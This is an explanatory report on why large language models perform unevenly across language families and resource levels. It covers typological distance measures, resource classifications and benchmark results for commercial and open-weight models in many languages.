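# Performance and behaviour gaps between language families in large language models, and what they mean for fairness

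## Language families, genera and how language models learn languages

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, translate, draft text and write code. The models accept dozens of languages, and some accept hundreds, but they work better in some languages than in others. In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a review of research on these differences, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) report that models generally do better in languages with a lot of digital text, and in languages whose structure resembles that of the languages dominating the training data. The strongest commercial systems have nearly closed the gap on several tests, but smaller models and many open-weight ones (models whose trained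 parameters anyone can download and run) still fail badly in particular languages.

Researchers often study these gaps by grouping languages by family. Family is a convenient label that combines ancestry, grammar, writing system and the amount of available text, each of which can affect a model separately. English, Hindi, Finnish, Turkish, Maltese and Yoruba show how much these factors can vary independently.

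### Ancestry, structure and script

A language family is a group of languages descended from one ancestor. English and Hindi both belong to the Indo-European family, and the other four languages belong to four other families. AUTOTYP (2013), a typological database, dates the dispersal of Indo-European to about 6,000 years ago and describes Uralic, the family of Finnish, as probably similar in age. Over such a period, related languages can diverge so much that their common origin reveals little about how they work today.

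Linguists therefore also use a smaller unit, the genus, a group of clearly related languages below the family, such as Germanic or Slavic. The usual reference for genera is the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database that 55 authors compiled from grammars and other descriptions. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology publishes the web edition, WALS Online (2013). The linguist Matthew Dryer, who drew up the classification in WALS Online, groups languages into a genus if they are fairly obviously related without systematic comparison, and he limits a genus's age to 3,500 to 4,000 years. He wants genera to be comparable in age across the world. Dryer calls his choices "educated guesses" because linguists have no tradition of dating groups this way.

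| Language | Family | Genus | Script | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Germanic | Latin | verb before object |
| Hindi | Indo-European | Indic | Devanagari | object before verb |
| Finnish | Uralic | Finnic | Latin | verb before object |
| Turkish | Turkic | Turkic | Latin | object before verb |
| Maltese | Afro-Asiatic | Semitic | Latin | verb before object |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | Defoid | Latin | verb before object |

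Typology classifies languages by structural features such as word order, word formation and sounds, regardless of ancestry. English puts the verb between subject and object, as in "the dog chased the cat". Dryer's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb* counts 488 languages with this dominant order and 564 that put the verb last. Hindi and Turkish both put the verb last, although they have no known common ancestor. English, a distant relative of Hindi, has the same order as Yoruba.

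Languages that share a script, or writing system, do not always belong to the same family or genus, and related languages can use different scripts. Five of the six languages in the table use the Latin alphabet, and each of the five comes from a different family. The only two related languages in the table, English and Hindi, use different scripts. Maltese is a Semitic language closely related to Arabic, but it is written in the Latin alphabet. A government can also change a language's script without changing its grammar, as Turkey did in 1928 when it replaced the Arabic script with the Latin one for Turkish.

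In *Are the LLMs Capable of Maintaining at Least the Language Genus?*, Mitrović, Kletz and colleagues consider grouping by family potentially misleading because English and Hindi, both Indo-European, differ in word order, script, sources of borrowed vocabulary and the amount of text available for training. They group by genus instead, which is an improvement, but languages within a genus can also differ in these ways. Turkish and Kazakh are both Turkic, but Kazakh is still written largely in Cyrillic and has far less text online.

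### Turning features into distances

To relate structure to model performance, researchers need to measure how much two languages differ. They usually take this measure, called typological distance, from URIEL, a knowledge base published in 2017 that combines WALS with other sources. URIEL breaks each feature into yes/no questions and stores the answers as a vector, a row of ones and zeros. It has separate vectors for syntax, sound patterns, sound inventory, family membership and location.

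Five questions about word order are enough to show the method. Dryer's *Hindi / Order of Object and Verb* gives the Hindi answer to the first two, and Dryer's *Yoruba / Order of Subject, Object and Verb* gives the Yoruba answer. The next two concern prepositions, which come before the noun ("in the house"), and postpositions, which come after it.

| Question | English | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
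| Verb before object? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Object before verb? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositions? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Postpositions? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjective before noun? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distance depends on the angle between two vectors. Its cosine is the number of questions to which both languages answer yes, divided by the square root of the first language's total of ones times the square root of the second's:

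cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

English and Hindi have three ones each and share one of them, so the cosine is 1/(√3 × √3), or 0.33, and the angle is 70.5 degrees. With only zeros and ones, the angle cannot exceed 90 degrees, so dividing by 90 gives a distance between 0 and 1, here 0.78. Yoruba has two ones, both shared with English, so their cosine is 2/(√3 × √2), or 0.82, the angle is 35.3 degrees and the distance is 0.39. Hindi and Yoruba share none, so they are at the maximum distance of 1.00. On these five questions, English is half as far from Yoruba, an unrelated West African language, as it is from Hindi, which is related to it.

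In *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024) had to work out this formula by trial because URIEL's documentation is ambiguous about it. They reproduced about 93% of the published syntactic distances by using the scaled angle and setting a value to one wherever any source gave a one. They could not explain some of the remaining distances.

Missing data is the more serious problem. Toossi and colleagues found no typological information for 1,251 of URIEL's 4,005 languages, or 31%. When only some of a language's values are missing, the procedure that best matches the published distances replaces them with zeros, so "unknown" counts as "no". In the example above, deleting the Hindi answer about adjectives would increase Hindi's distance from English from 0.78 to 1.00. When every value is missing, the procedure fills the whole vector with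 ones, which makes all undocumented languages appear identical.

*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) fixed part of this problem by adding five databases and not computing distances between languages with no recorded features in common. The original URIEL gave Croatian and Serbian, which are mutually intelligible, a typological distance of 0.90; the new version gives them a distance of 0. Even with the added databases, 87% of all values were missing. URIEL+ offers several statistical methods for estimating them, which improve coverage but can reintroduce the influence of language family. One method in the original URIEL, for example, predicts a missing value from languages that are similar in location, structure and ancestry. A distance computed from such estimates partly measures kinship, so researchers cannot use it to cleanly separate the effect of structure from that of family.

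Coarse categories cause another kind of error. WALS allows only one value per feature for each language. Baylor, Ploeger and Bjerva (2023), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Typological Databases in NLP*, compared a handful of its features with those of Grambank, a newer database, and found that the two agreed in only 69% of cases on average. Some disagreements are mistakes, but many arise because usage is a matter of degree. In the French text collections that Baylor and colleagues examined, the share of adjectives placed after the noun ranged from 34% in one sample of speech to 72% in a sample that included medical writing. The label "no dominant order" covers both a language that alternates between three orders and one whose order is entirely free. *Multilingual Gradient Word-Order Typology from Universal Dependencies* (2024) replaces such labels with measured proportions, though so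 far for fewer than 100 languages.

Overlapping questions also distort the result. Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025) note in *Modality Matching Matters* that URIEL+ treats "subject-object-verb" and "subject-verb-object" as independent facts, although a yes to one nearly always means a no to the other. The toy example has the same flaw because its second and fourth questions mostly repeat the first and third. Without them, the result for English and Hindi would be 0.61 instead of 0.78. Ng and colleagues also found that the family vectors give German's kinship with English no more weight than its kinship with Hindi, which erases the distinction between genus and family.

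Studies of language models commonly measure a language's distance from English, because English dominates most training data. But two languages equally far from English may have little in common with each other, and measuring from another language changes the ranking. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) used both English and Chinese as reference points. By its measurements, Japanese and Indonesian are both far from English but relatively close to Chinese. Languages closer to English also tend to have more data, since many of them are well-documented European languages. A correlation between distance from English and a model's scores is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that grammar causes the differences in scores.

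### How a model meets a language

Language models learn from text alone, as Shani and colleagues stress, without the sounds and prior knowledge of meaning that a human reader brings. They receive no family tree or table of linguistic features, so ancestry can matter only through its effects on the text: shared words, similar constructions and, sometimes, shared letters.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into units called tokens. It uses a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments that its developers derive from a sample of text, usually by merging sequences that often occur together. The tokenizer tends to keep common English words whole but splits words of a language that was rare in the sample. Fertility measures this splitting as the average number of tokens per word. A related measure, the byte premium, is how many more bytes of storage one language needs than another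 for the same content.

Developers then pretrain the model on trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. The model reads a sequence of tokens, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and incurs a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats. All languages share the same parameters, so training on one can help or harm performance in another. The training text is very unevenly spread across languages. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) notes that about 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of developers' training text, is in twenty languages.

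A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Developers change this in post-training, first by training the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on preferences, where people or other models compare two answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety behaviour, tone and the tendency to reply in the user's language come largely from post-training, but many languages have hardly any original material for it. When Zamir and colleagues adapted a model to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori, they first continued pretraining on cleaned web text, machine-translated English text and some original English. For the instruction stage, they had to translate most of the examples from larger languages, so a model learns how to behave in Chichewa largely from translations.

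### Resource levels

A language's resource level is the amount of usable digital text and labelled data it has. Labelled data is text to which people have added the answers a program should learn, such as translations or grammatical tags. The most often used scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts 2,485 languages into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and the number of datasets in two large research catalogues to measure labelled data.

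| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Maltese, Zulu |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

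The classes follow neither family nor number of speakers. Finnish, with about five million speakers, is in class 4 with Hindi, which has hundreds of millions. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers and is in class 2 with Maltese, which has about half a million.

The counting was crude, because a dataset counted as one unit whatever its size, and the number of Wikipedia pages is a poor guide where software wrote most of them, as in Cebuano, a Philippine language in class 3. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising the classes by the size of web collections. Zamir and colleagues, who call the scale foundational but older than the era of large language models, replaced it with four tiers based on the number of words in a filtered web collection: up to 5 million, up to 2 billion, up to 100 billion, and above. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual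 search, still uses the old classes, with classes 0 to 2 merged into "low", class 3 as "mid", and classes 4 and 5 as "high". Because resource level predicts scores well, a study's findings can depend on which of these scales it uses.

### Kinds of multilingual test

Most comparisons between languages use translated tests. Zamir and colleagues, for example, had people translate Global MMLU-Lite, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, into Chichewa, Māori and Inuktitut. Since every language gets the same questions, a difference in score should come from the language, but it may also come from a clumsy translation. The questions also still reflect the outlook of the place where they were first written. Tests originally written in each language, such as local school exams, avoid both problems and cover things its speakers care about. However, their scores are difficult to compare across languages,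 since a Yoruba exam may be harder than a Finnish one.

Multiple-choice scores can understate the gap between languages because they include correct guesses. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model scored 85% in English and 55% in Yoruba, its Yoruba score would be about two thirds of its English score. Correcting for guessing with (score − 0.25)/0.75 gives 0.80 and 0.40, so the Yoruba score would be half the English one. Some tests need a stricter baseline than random guessing. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned WALS into multiple-choice questions about grammar. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 36.7% correctly, which beat chance but not the strategy of always choosing the most common answer.

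Multiple choice also tests only reading. In free generation the model has to write its answer, which reveals weaknesses in spelling, grammar and wording, as well as failures of language fidelity (answering in the language of the question). MultiQ, which Mitrović and colleagues reused for their study of genera, has the same 200 open-ended questions in 137 languages, which gives 27,400 answers to mark per model. MultiQ used GPT-4 to mark them and a separate program to identify the language of each answer. A language model used as a marker may be less reliable in the same languages where the models under test are weak.

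MultiBLiMP tests grammar in 101 languages without requiring the model to produce answers. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of agreement, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. This isolates grammar cleanly, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest commercial systems often do not provide.

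## How large the gap is, by language and by model

The strongest commercial models have closed most of the gap on translated exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists the scores of its Claude models in 14 languages as a percentage of each model's English score. In the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches at least 99.2% of its English score in every language except Yoruba, where it reaches 98.5%. Haiku 5.5, the weakest model on the page, reaches 87.0% in Yoruba. In the 2025 version, the Yoruba figures were 78.9% for the first model listed, an earlier Opus, and 46.1% for Haiku 3.5.

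| Language | Family | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus, 2025 | Haiku 3.5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Indo-European | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 94.6 |
| Portuguese | Indo-European | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 94.6 |
| Italian | Indo-European | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| French | Indo-European | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 95.3 |
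| German | Indo-European | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 97.1 | 92.5 |
| Hindi | Indo-European | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 80.1 |
| Bengali | Indo-European | 99.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 72.9 |
| Indonesian | Austronesian | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 91.2 |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 84.7 |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 97.7 | 96.7 | 90.9 |
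| Korean | Koreanic | 99.6 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 89.1 |
| Japanese | Japonic | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 90.8 |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 89.5 | 64.7 |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 78.9 | 46.1 |

Language family explains little of how the languages rank. Haiku 3.5 did worse in Hindi and Bengali, which are related to English, than in the unrelated Korean, Japanese or Indonesian. Its figure for Swahili was 18.6 points higher than for Yoruba, although the two languages belong to the same family.

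The 2025 and 2026 columns come from different tests, so the rise between them doesn't cleanly measure progress. In 2025 Anthropic used professional translations of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The 2026 scores come from Global-MMLU, which extends MMLU to 42 languages, and the models now reason at their maximum effort setting before answering. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered. These make up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a single score, which is more than Fable 5.2's entire shortfall in Yoruba.

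But scores on the same test have also risen. According to Anthropic's May 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6's Global-MMLU score in Yoruba was 84% of its English score, and Opus 4.8's was 91%. The later Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reach 93.6% and 96.3%. Some of the settings differ, but probably not by enough to explain gains of that size.

When scores are this high, a small gap in accuracy can mean a large gap in the number of mistakes. Suppose a model answers 94% of the questions correctly in English, and its Yoruba score is 98.5% of its English score. It gets 92.6% right in Yoruba, so it makes about a quarter more mistakes than in English (7.4% against 6%). If a model scores 90% in English and 87.0% of that in Yoruba, it gets 78.3% right in Yoruba and makes more than twice as many mistakes as in English (21.7% against 10%).

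### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) rates GPT-5 as "generally on par with existing models" on MMLU questions professionally translated into 13 languages. Slator, a translation trade publication, reports in *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* that the reasoning version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than OpenAI's earlier o3 model in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and slightly better in eight other languages, including Hindi, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba. The differences are too small to prove much, but they fit a pattern in which models have little room left to improve in European languages.

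The best side-by-side figures for the three companies' models come from the Opus 4.8 system card, for which Anthropic also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures are percentages of correct answers, not of the English score. Igbo, like Yoruba, is a major language of Nigeria, and all three African languages in the table belong to the Niger-Congo family.

| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
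|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| Chichewa | 89.2 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 72.0 |
| Yoruba | 88.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 76.9 |
| Igbo | 89.3 | 86.4 | 82.9 | 71.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gaps, scoring 5 to 6 points lower than in English, compared with roughly 7 to 10 points for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8. It still made twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English. Anthropic chose the settings for its competitors' models, but its own Opus 4.8 came last of the three flagship models in Igbo and Chichewa.

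Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, was 1.1 points behind Opus 4.8 in English but 11 points behind in Igbo and 13.6 in Chichewa. A buyer who compared the two on English alone would see almost no difference. The ranking of the three African languages also varies by model. Yoruba was the weakest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest for Sonnet 4.6. A fixed property of the languages, such as their grammar, cannot explain this reversal. Differences in how the companies train their models are a more likely cause.

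### Dialogue games in 30 languages

Exam questions test whether a model can read a language and recall facts in it. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use a language over several turns, by having nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. The languages are the 24 official languages of the European Union plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. In each game, the same model plays every role. In Taboo, one copy describes a word without using certain forbidden words, and another copy guesses it. In other games, the players negotiate how to divide objects, find a route across a map described in text, or work out whether two pictures match.

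A program checks every move against the rules and stops the game if the model breaks the required format. The final score is the share of games the model finishes, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. A model that finishes 90% of its games with an average quality of 80% scores 72. Each model played 400 episodes per language, or 380 in Chinese, where a game about five-letter words does not work, for a total of about 108,000 episodes.

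| Model | English | Chinese | Finnish | Estonian | Romanian | Irish | Maltese | Mean of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 74.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 73.9 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.1 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 62.8 | 61.6 | 58.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
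| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 68.4 | 54.8 | 39.8 | 53.9 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.6 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 16.9 | 34.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 61.7 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 40.1 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 43.4 | 31.5 | 36.0 | 19.3 | 12.3 | 40.5 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 18.0 | 18.6 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 16.0 |

The first two models are commercial and the other seven are open-weight. GPT-5.4 scored higher in Finnish, Estonian and Maltese than in English, and its lowest score was in Romanian. In every official EU language, both commercial models beat every open-weight one, by margins ranging from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish.

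All seven open-weight models did worst in Irish or Maltese. In its weakest EU language, each scored between 10.7% and 61.7% of its English score, while the two commercial models scored more than 80% of theirs. GPT-5.4 scored 84.9 on the same Irish games on which Gemma-4 scored 16.9, so the games were playable in Irish. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well in Maltese as in English, so Maltese is unlikely to be too difficult for an open-weight model.

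Size does not explain the ranking either. Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, finished behind the far smaller Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6. Two of the three Chinese-developed models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, had their highest scores in Chinese, but GPT-5.4 still beat both in Chinese by at least 20 points.

The low scores of the commercial models warrant more caution. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language once, with some randomness in the models' answers, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.2 translated the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected them, and native speakers checked only the German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian versions. In a few combinations of game and language, almost no model finished a game, which Hakimov and colleagues attribute to faults in the program that reads the answers. Such a fault in one of the 14 games can remove about 7% of a language's episodes.

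That may have happened in Romanian, and in Spanish, where Opus 4.8 had its lowest score in any EU language, 70.0. Spanish text is abundant, and the later Opus 5.5 reaches 99.3% of its English score in Spanish on Global-MMLU, so a fault in the Spanish games is at least as plausible as a real weakness in the language. The translating models also came from the same companies as the two commercial models tested, and the wording of the translations may have suited these newer models, although Hakimov and colleagues did not test this.

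The study included no Gemini model, and its commercial models are no longer the newest. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has an entry for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026. Languages with similar scores can still differ in price, as the median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English.

### Reading comprehension and translation

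A simpler test gave a different ranking. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 40 very short scenarios in 12 languages. One scenario was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the English originals into their native languages. For comparison, 40 native speakers of each language took the same test. Each person answered every question three times, and each model did the same in 40 separate runs.

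| Language | Family | Humans | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Indo-European | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | Indo-European | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | Indo-European | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | Indo-European | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| German | Indo-European | 94 | 87 | 82 | 88 |
| Dutch | Indo-European | 95 | 77 | 89 | 85 |
| Russian | Indo-European | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
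| Greek | Indo-European | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Turkish | Turkic | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| Japanese | Japonic | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

The figures are estimated percentages of correct answers. All three models scored below native speakers in every language, though the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-4o in Spanish or DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in the three Romance languages (Spanish, Italian and Catalan) than in English, which ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. Grok-3's scores in its top five languages, which included English, did not differ significantly.

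Japanese scores of 51% to 59% are close to the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. However, Grok-3 was more consistent than people across the three repetitions in nine languages, including Japanese, so it tended to repeat the same wrong answers rather than make random mistakes.

Moskvina and colleagues report that accuracy fell with distance from Spanish, while distance from English had a weaker effect and, for GPT-4o, a slightly positive one. This evidence is suggestive at best. They chose Spanish as a reference point because the models had done best in it, so some decline with distance from Spanish was likely. Their statistical model also treats thousands of answers as evidence about language distance, although they compared only 12 languages. All three models now have successors, and the questions cover a narrow range of sentence types.

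The two studies also disagree on particular languages. Greek was near the bottom in the comprehension test, but in the dialogue games it was GLM-5.2's best EU language, and GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 in it. Romance languages led the comprehension test, but Spanish, Portuguese and Romanian were among Opus 4.8's weakest in the games. Neither result refutes the other, because the models and tasks differ, but a language's rank in a single test is weak evidence about its whole genus.

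Translation offers a more direct test of relatedness, because researchers can compare pairs of related languages with pairs of unrelated ones. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with a benchmark called Translation Tangles. The study tested open-weight models in 24 translation directions and measured quality mainly with BLEU, which scores how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a human reference. It uses "family" to mean roughly a genus, such as Romance or Germanic.

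| Model size (parameters) | Same-family BLEU | Cross-family BLEU | Gap | Cross-family as share of same-family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 10.37 | 6.18 | 4.19 | 60% |
| 7 to 30 billion | 20.99 | 15.00 | 5.99 | 71% |
| Over 30 billion | 29.11 | 25.13 | 3.98 | 86% |

Sayeedi and colleagues emphasise that the gap falls from 5.99 points for medium models to 3.98 for large ones. Small models have a smaller gap than medium ones, at 4.19, because small models translate badly in both groups. The last column shows the trend more clearly, as cross-family translation steadily catches up with increasing model size. Two other measures, which compare meaning more than wording, also show the gap narrowing from small to medium to large models.

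It is less clear whether ancestry explains the gap. Among the 12 general-purpose pairs that Sayeedi and colleagues list, only German and English share a sub-family. The cross-family group includes French–German and Russian–English, but also Gujarati, Kazakh and Bengali paired with English, for which far less translated text exists. The gap is therefore largely the difference between German–English translation and everything else, and Sayeedi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the amount of training data. Even their best model scored almost zero in some directions, such as English to Turkish.

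### Languages outside the European tests

Hakimov and colleagues tested no languages from sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The gaps there were recently very large. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI and outside researchers translated ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, into five African languages. GPT-4 scored 89.7% in English and 83.5% in Swahili, but only 27% to 32% in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba, little better than guessing among four options. Its successor GPT-4o scored between 65.8% and 75.4% in those four languages.

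Swahili and Northern Sotho are closely related within their language family, since both are Bantu languages, but GPT-4 scored 53.5 points higher in Swahili. Evidently, little of GPT-4's ability in Swahili carried over to Northern Sotho. With GPT-4o the difference fell to 16.5 points.

The Opus 4.8 system card shows that by May 2026 the leading models scored between 83% and 89% in Igbo, Yoruba and Chichewa on a harder set of questions. Opus 4.8 scored 86.7% in Somali, an Afro-Asiatic language, 6.3 points below English. The best models' scores in African languages have risen from near chance to moderately below English, while cheaper models remain well behind. Hakimov and colleagues report that separate benchmarks for African, Southeast Asian, Indian and Turkic languages still show a gap for languages with little text.

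Developers test more languages than they report individually. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also includes results on MILU, which covers ten Indian languages plus English, and INCLUDE, which draws on regional exams in 44 languages. MILU adds four Dravidian languages, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, that the dialogue games and the comprehension study leave out. But Anthropic reports both results as average accuracy, which can hide a serious failure. If a model's score dropped by 22 points in one of 44 languages, the average would fall by half a point.

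Indigenous languages of the Americas are almost absent from these results, though Zamir and colleagues did translate exam questions into Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. Neither the developers' per-language tables nor the studies by Hakimov, Moskvina and Sayeedi include any Quechuan, Mayan or Uto-Aztecan language, although Quechua and Nahuatl each have more than a million speakers. They also leave out the Pama-Nyungan languages of Australia, the Trans-New Guinea languages and the Nilotic languages of East Africa. Smaller specialist benchmarks may cover some of these languages, but buyers can't learn from the main published scores how well a model serves their speakers.

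Benchmarks also cover few languages. Global-MMLU includes 42, which is many by current standards but less than 2% of the languages that Joshi and colleagues sorted by resource level. Most of the missing languages are in the lowest-resource class. Low coverage and low performance probably share a cause, since translators, exam papers and digital text are all scarce for the same languages. If so, the published gaps understate the real ones.

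### Where distance from English predicts the gap

The dialogue game scores allow a rough check of the claim that models do worse in languages distant from English. The table below averages the scores by genus, with the three Uralic languages grouped together. The last column is the mean of all seven open-weight models.

| Group | Languages tested | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Open-weight models |
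|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 5 | 90.2 | 83.4 | 52.6 |
| Slavic | 9 | 90.5 | 81.5 | 48.6 |
| Romance | 5 | 86.3 | 75.7 | 48.0 |
| Greek | 1 | 91.4 | 75.5 | 48.7 |
| Baltic | 2 | 84.9 | 77.0 | 41.5 |
| Celtic (Irish) | 1 | 84.9 | 76.3 | 26.3 |
| Uralic | 3 | 89.0 | 79.9 | 44.4 |
| Turkic (Turkish) | 1 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 43.5 |
| Semitic | 2 | 85.6 | 72.4 | 37.6 |
| Chinese | 1 | 91.3 | 73.9 | 54.6 |

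The claim is roughly true of the open-weight models. They did best in Chinese and the Germanic languages, somewhat worse in Slavic, Romance and Greek, and worse again in Uralic, Turkish and Semitic. But Irish, an Indo-European language related to English, has the lowest average, and Chinese, which is unrelated to English and uses a different script, has the highest. Hakimov and colleagues report that leaving out the word game raises the Chinese scores by two to six points, and Chinese stays near the top of the list. They also found a strong correlation between the open-weight models' scores and the amount of public web text in each language (0.72 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking).

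GPT-5.4 shows no such pattern. Its averages for Turkish, Chinese, Greek and Slavic are all slightly above its Germanic average, and its scores barely correlate with the amount of web text in each language. Opus 4.8 falls in between. It scored highest in the Germanic languages and lowest in the Semitic ones, 11 points below, although its poor Romance average does not fit the pattern. With one run per language and only one or two languages in several groups, differences of a few points could easily be noise.

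The ranking of related languages can also change from one model to another. Arabic and Maltese are both Semitic, but GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in Maltese than in Arabic, while Mistral-Large-3 scored 27 points higher in Arabic. If distance from English were decisive, the same language should at least be harder for both models.

Languages distant from English fare worse in smaller and open-weight models. They also fare worse when they have little text, as with Igbo and Chichewa, in which even the leading models of mid-2026 lost between 5 and 10 points on exam questions. This pattern does not hold for distant languages with plenty of text, such as Chinese, Japanese and Korean on Global-MMLU, or for GPT-5.4 across most European languages. Irish is another exception, because it is related to English but has little text, and open-weight models did worse in it than in any unrelated language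 in the test.

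## Unequal training data and transfer between related languages

Open-weight models' low scores in Irish suggest that the amount of training data matters more than a language's family. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because a model can apply what it learns from one language to another, and many researchers expect related languages to benefit most.

### How uneven the text is

According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. About 1.5 billion people, less than a fifth of the world's population, speak it as a first or second language. The languages of poorer countries have far less text than their numbers of speakers would suggest. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in more than 400 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have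 less than 0.3% as much text there as English, although Hindi has dozens of times as many speakers as Hebrew.

The shortage quickly becomes severe further down the list. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) combined 24 public sources and counted the languages with enough text to train even a small model.

| Tokens available for training | Languages |
|---|---|
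| Any | 1,572 |
| 100,000 | 1,329 |
| 1 million | 252 |
| 10 million | 167 |
| 100 million | 48 |
| 1 billion | 28 |

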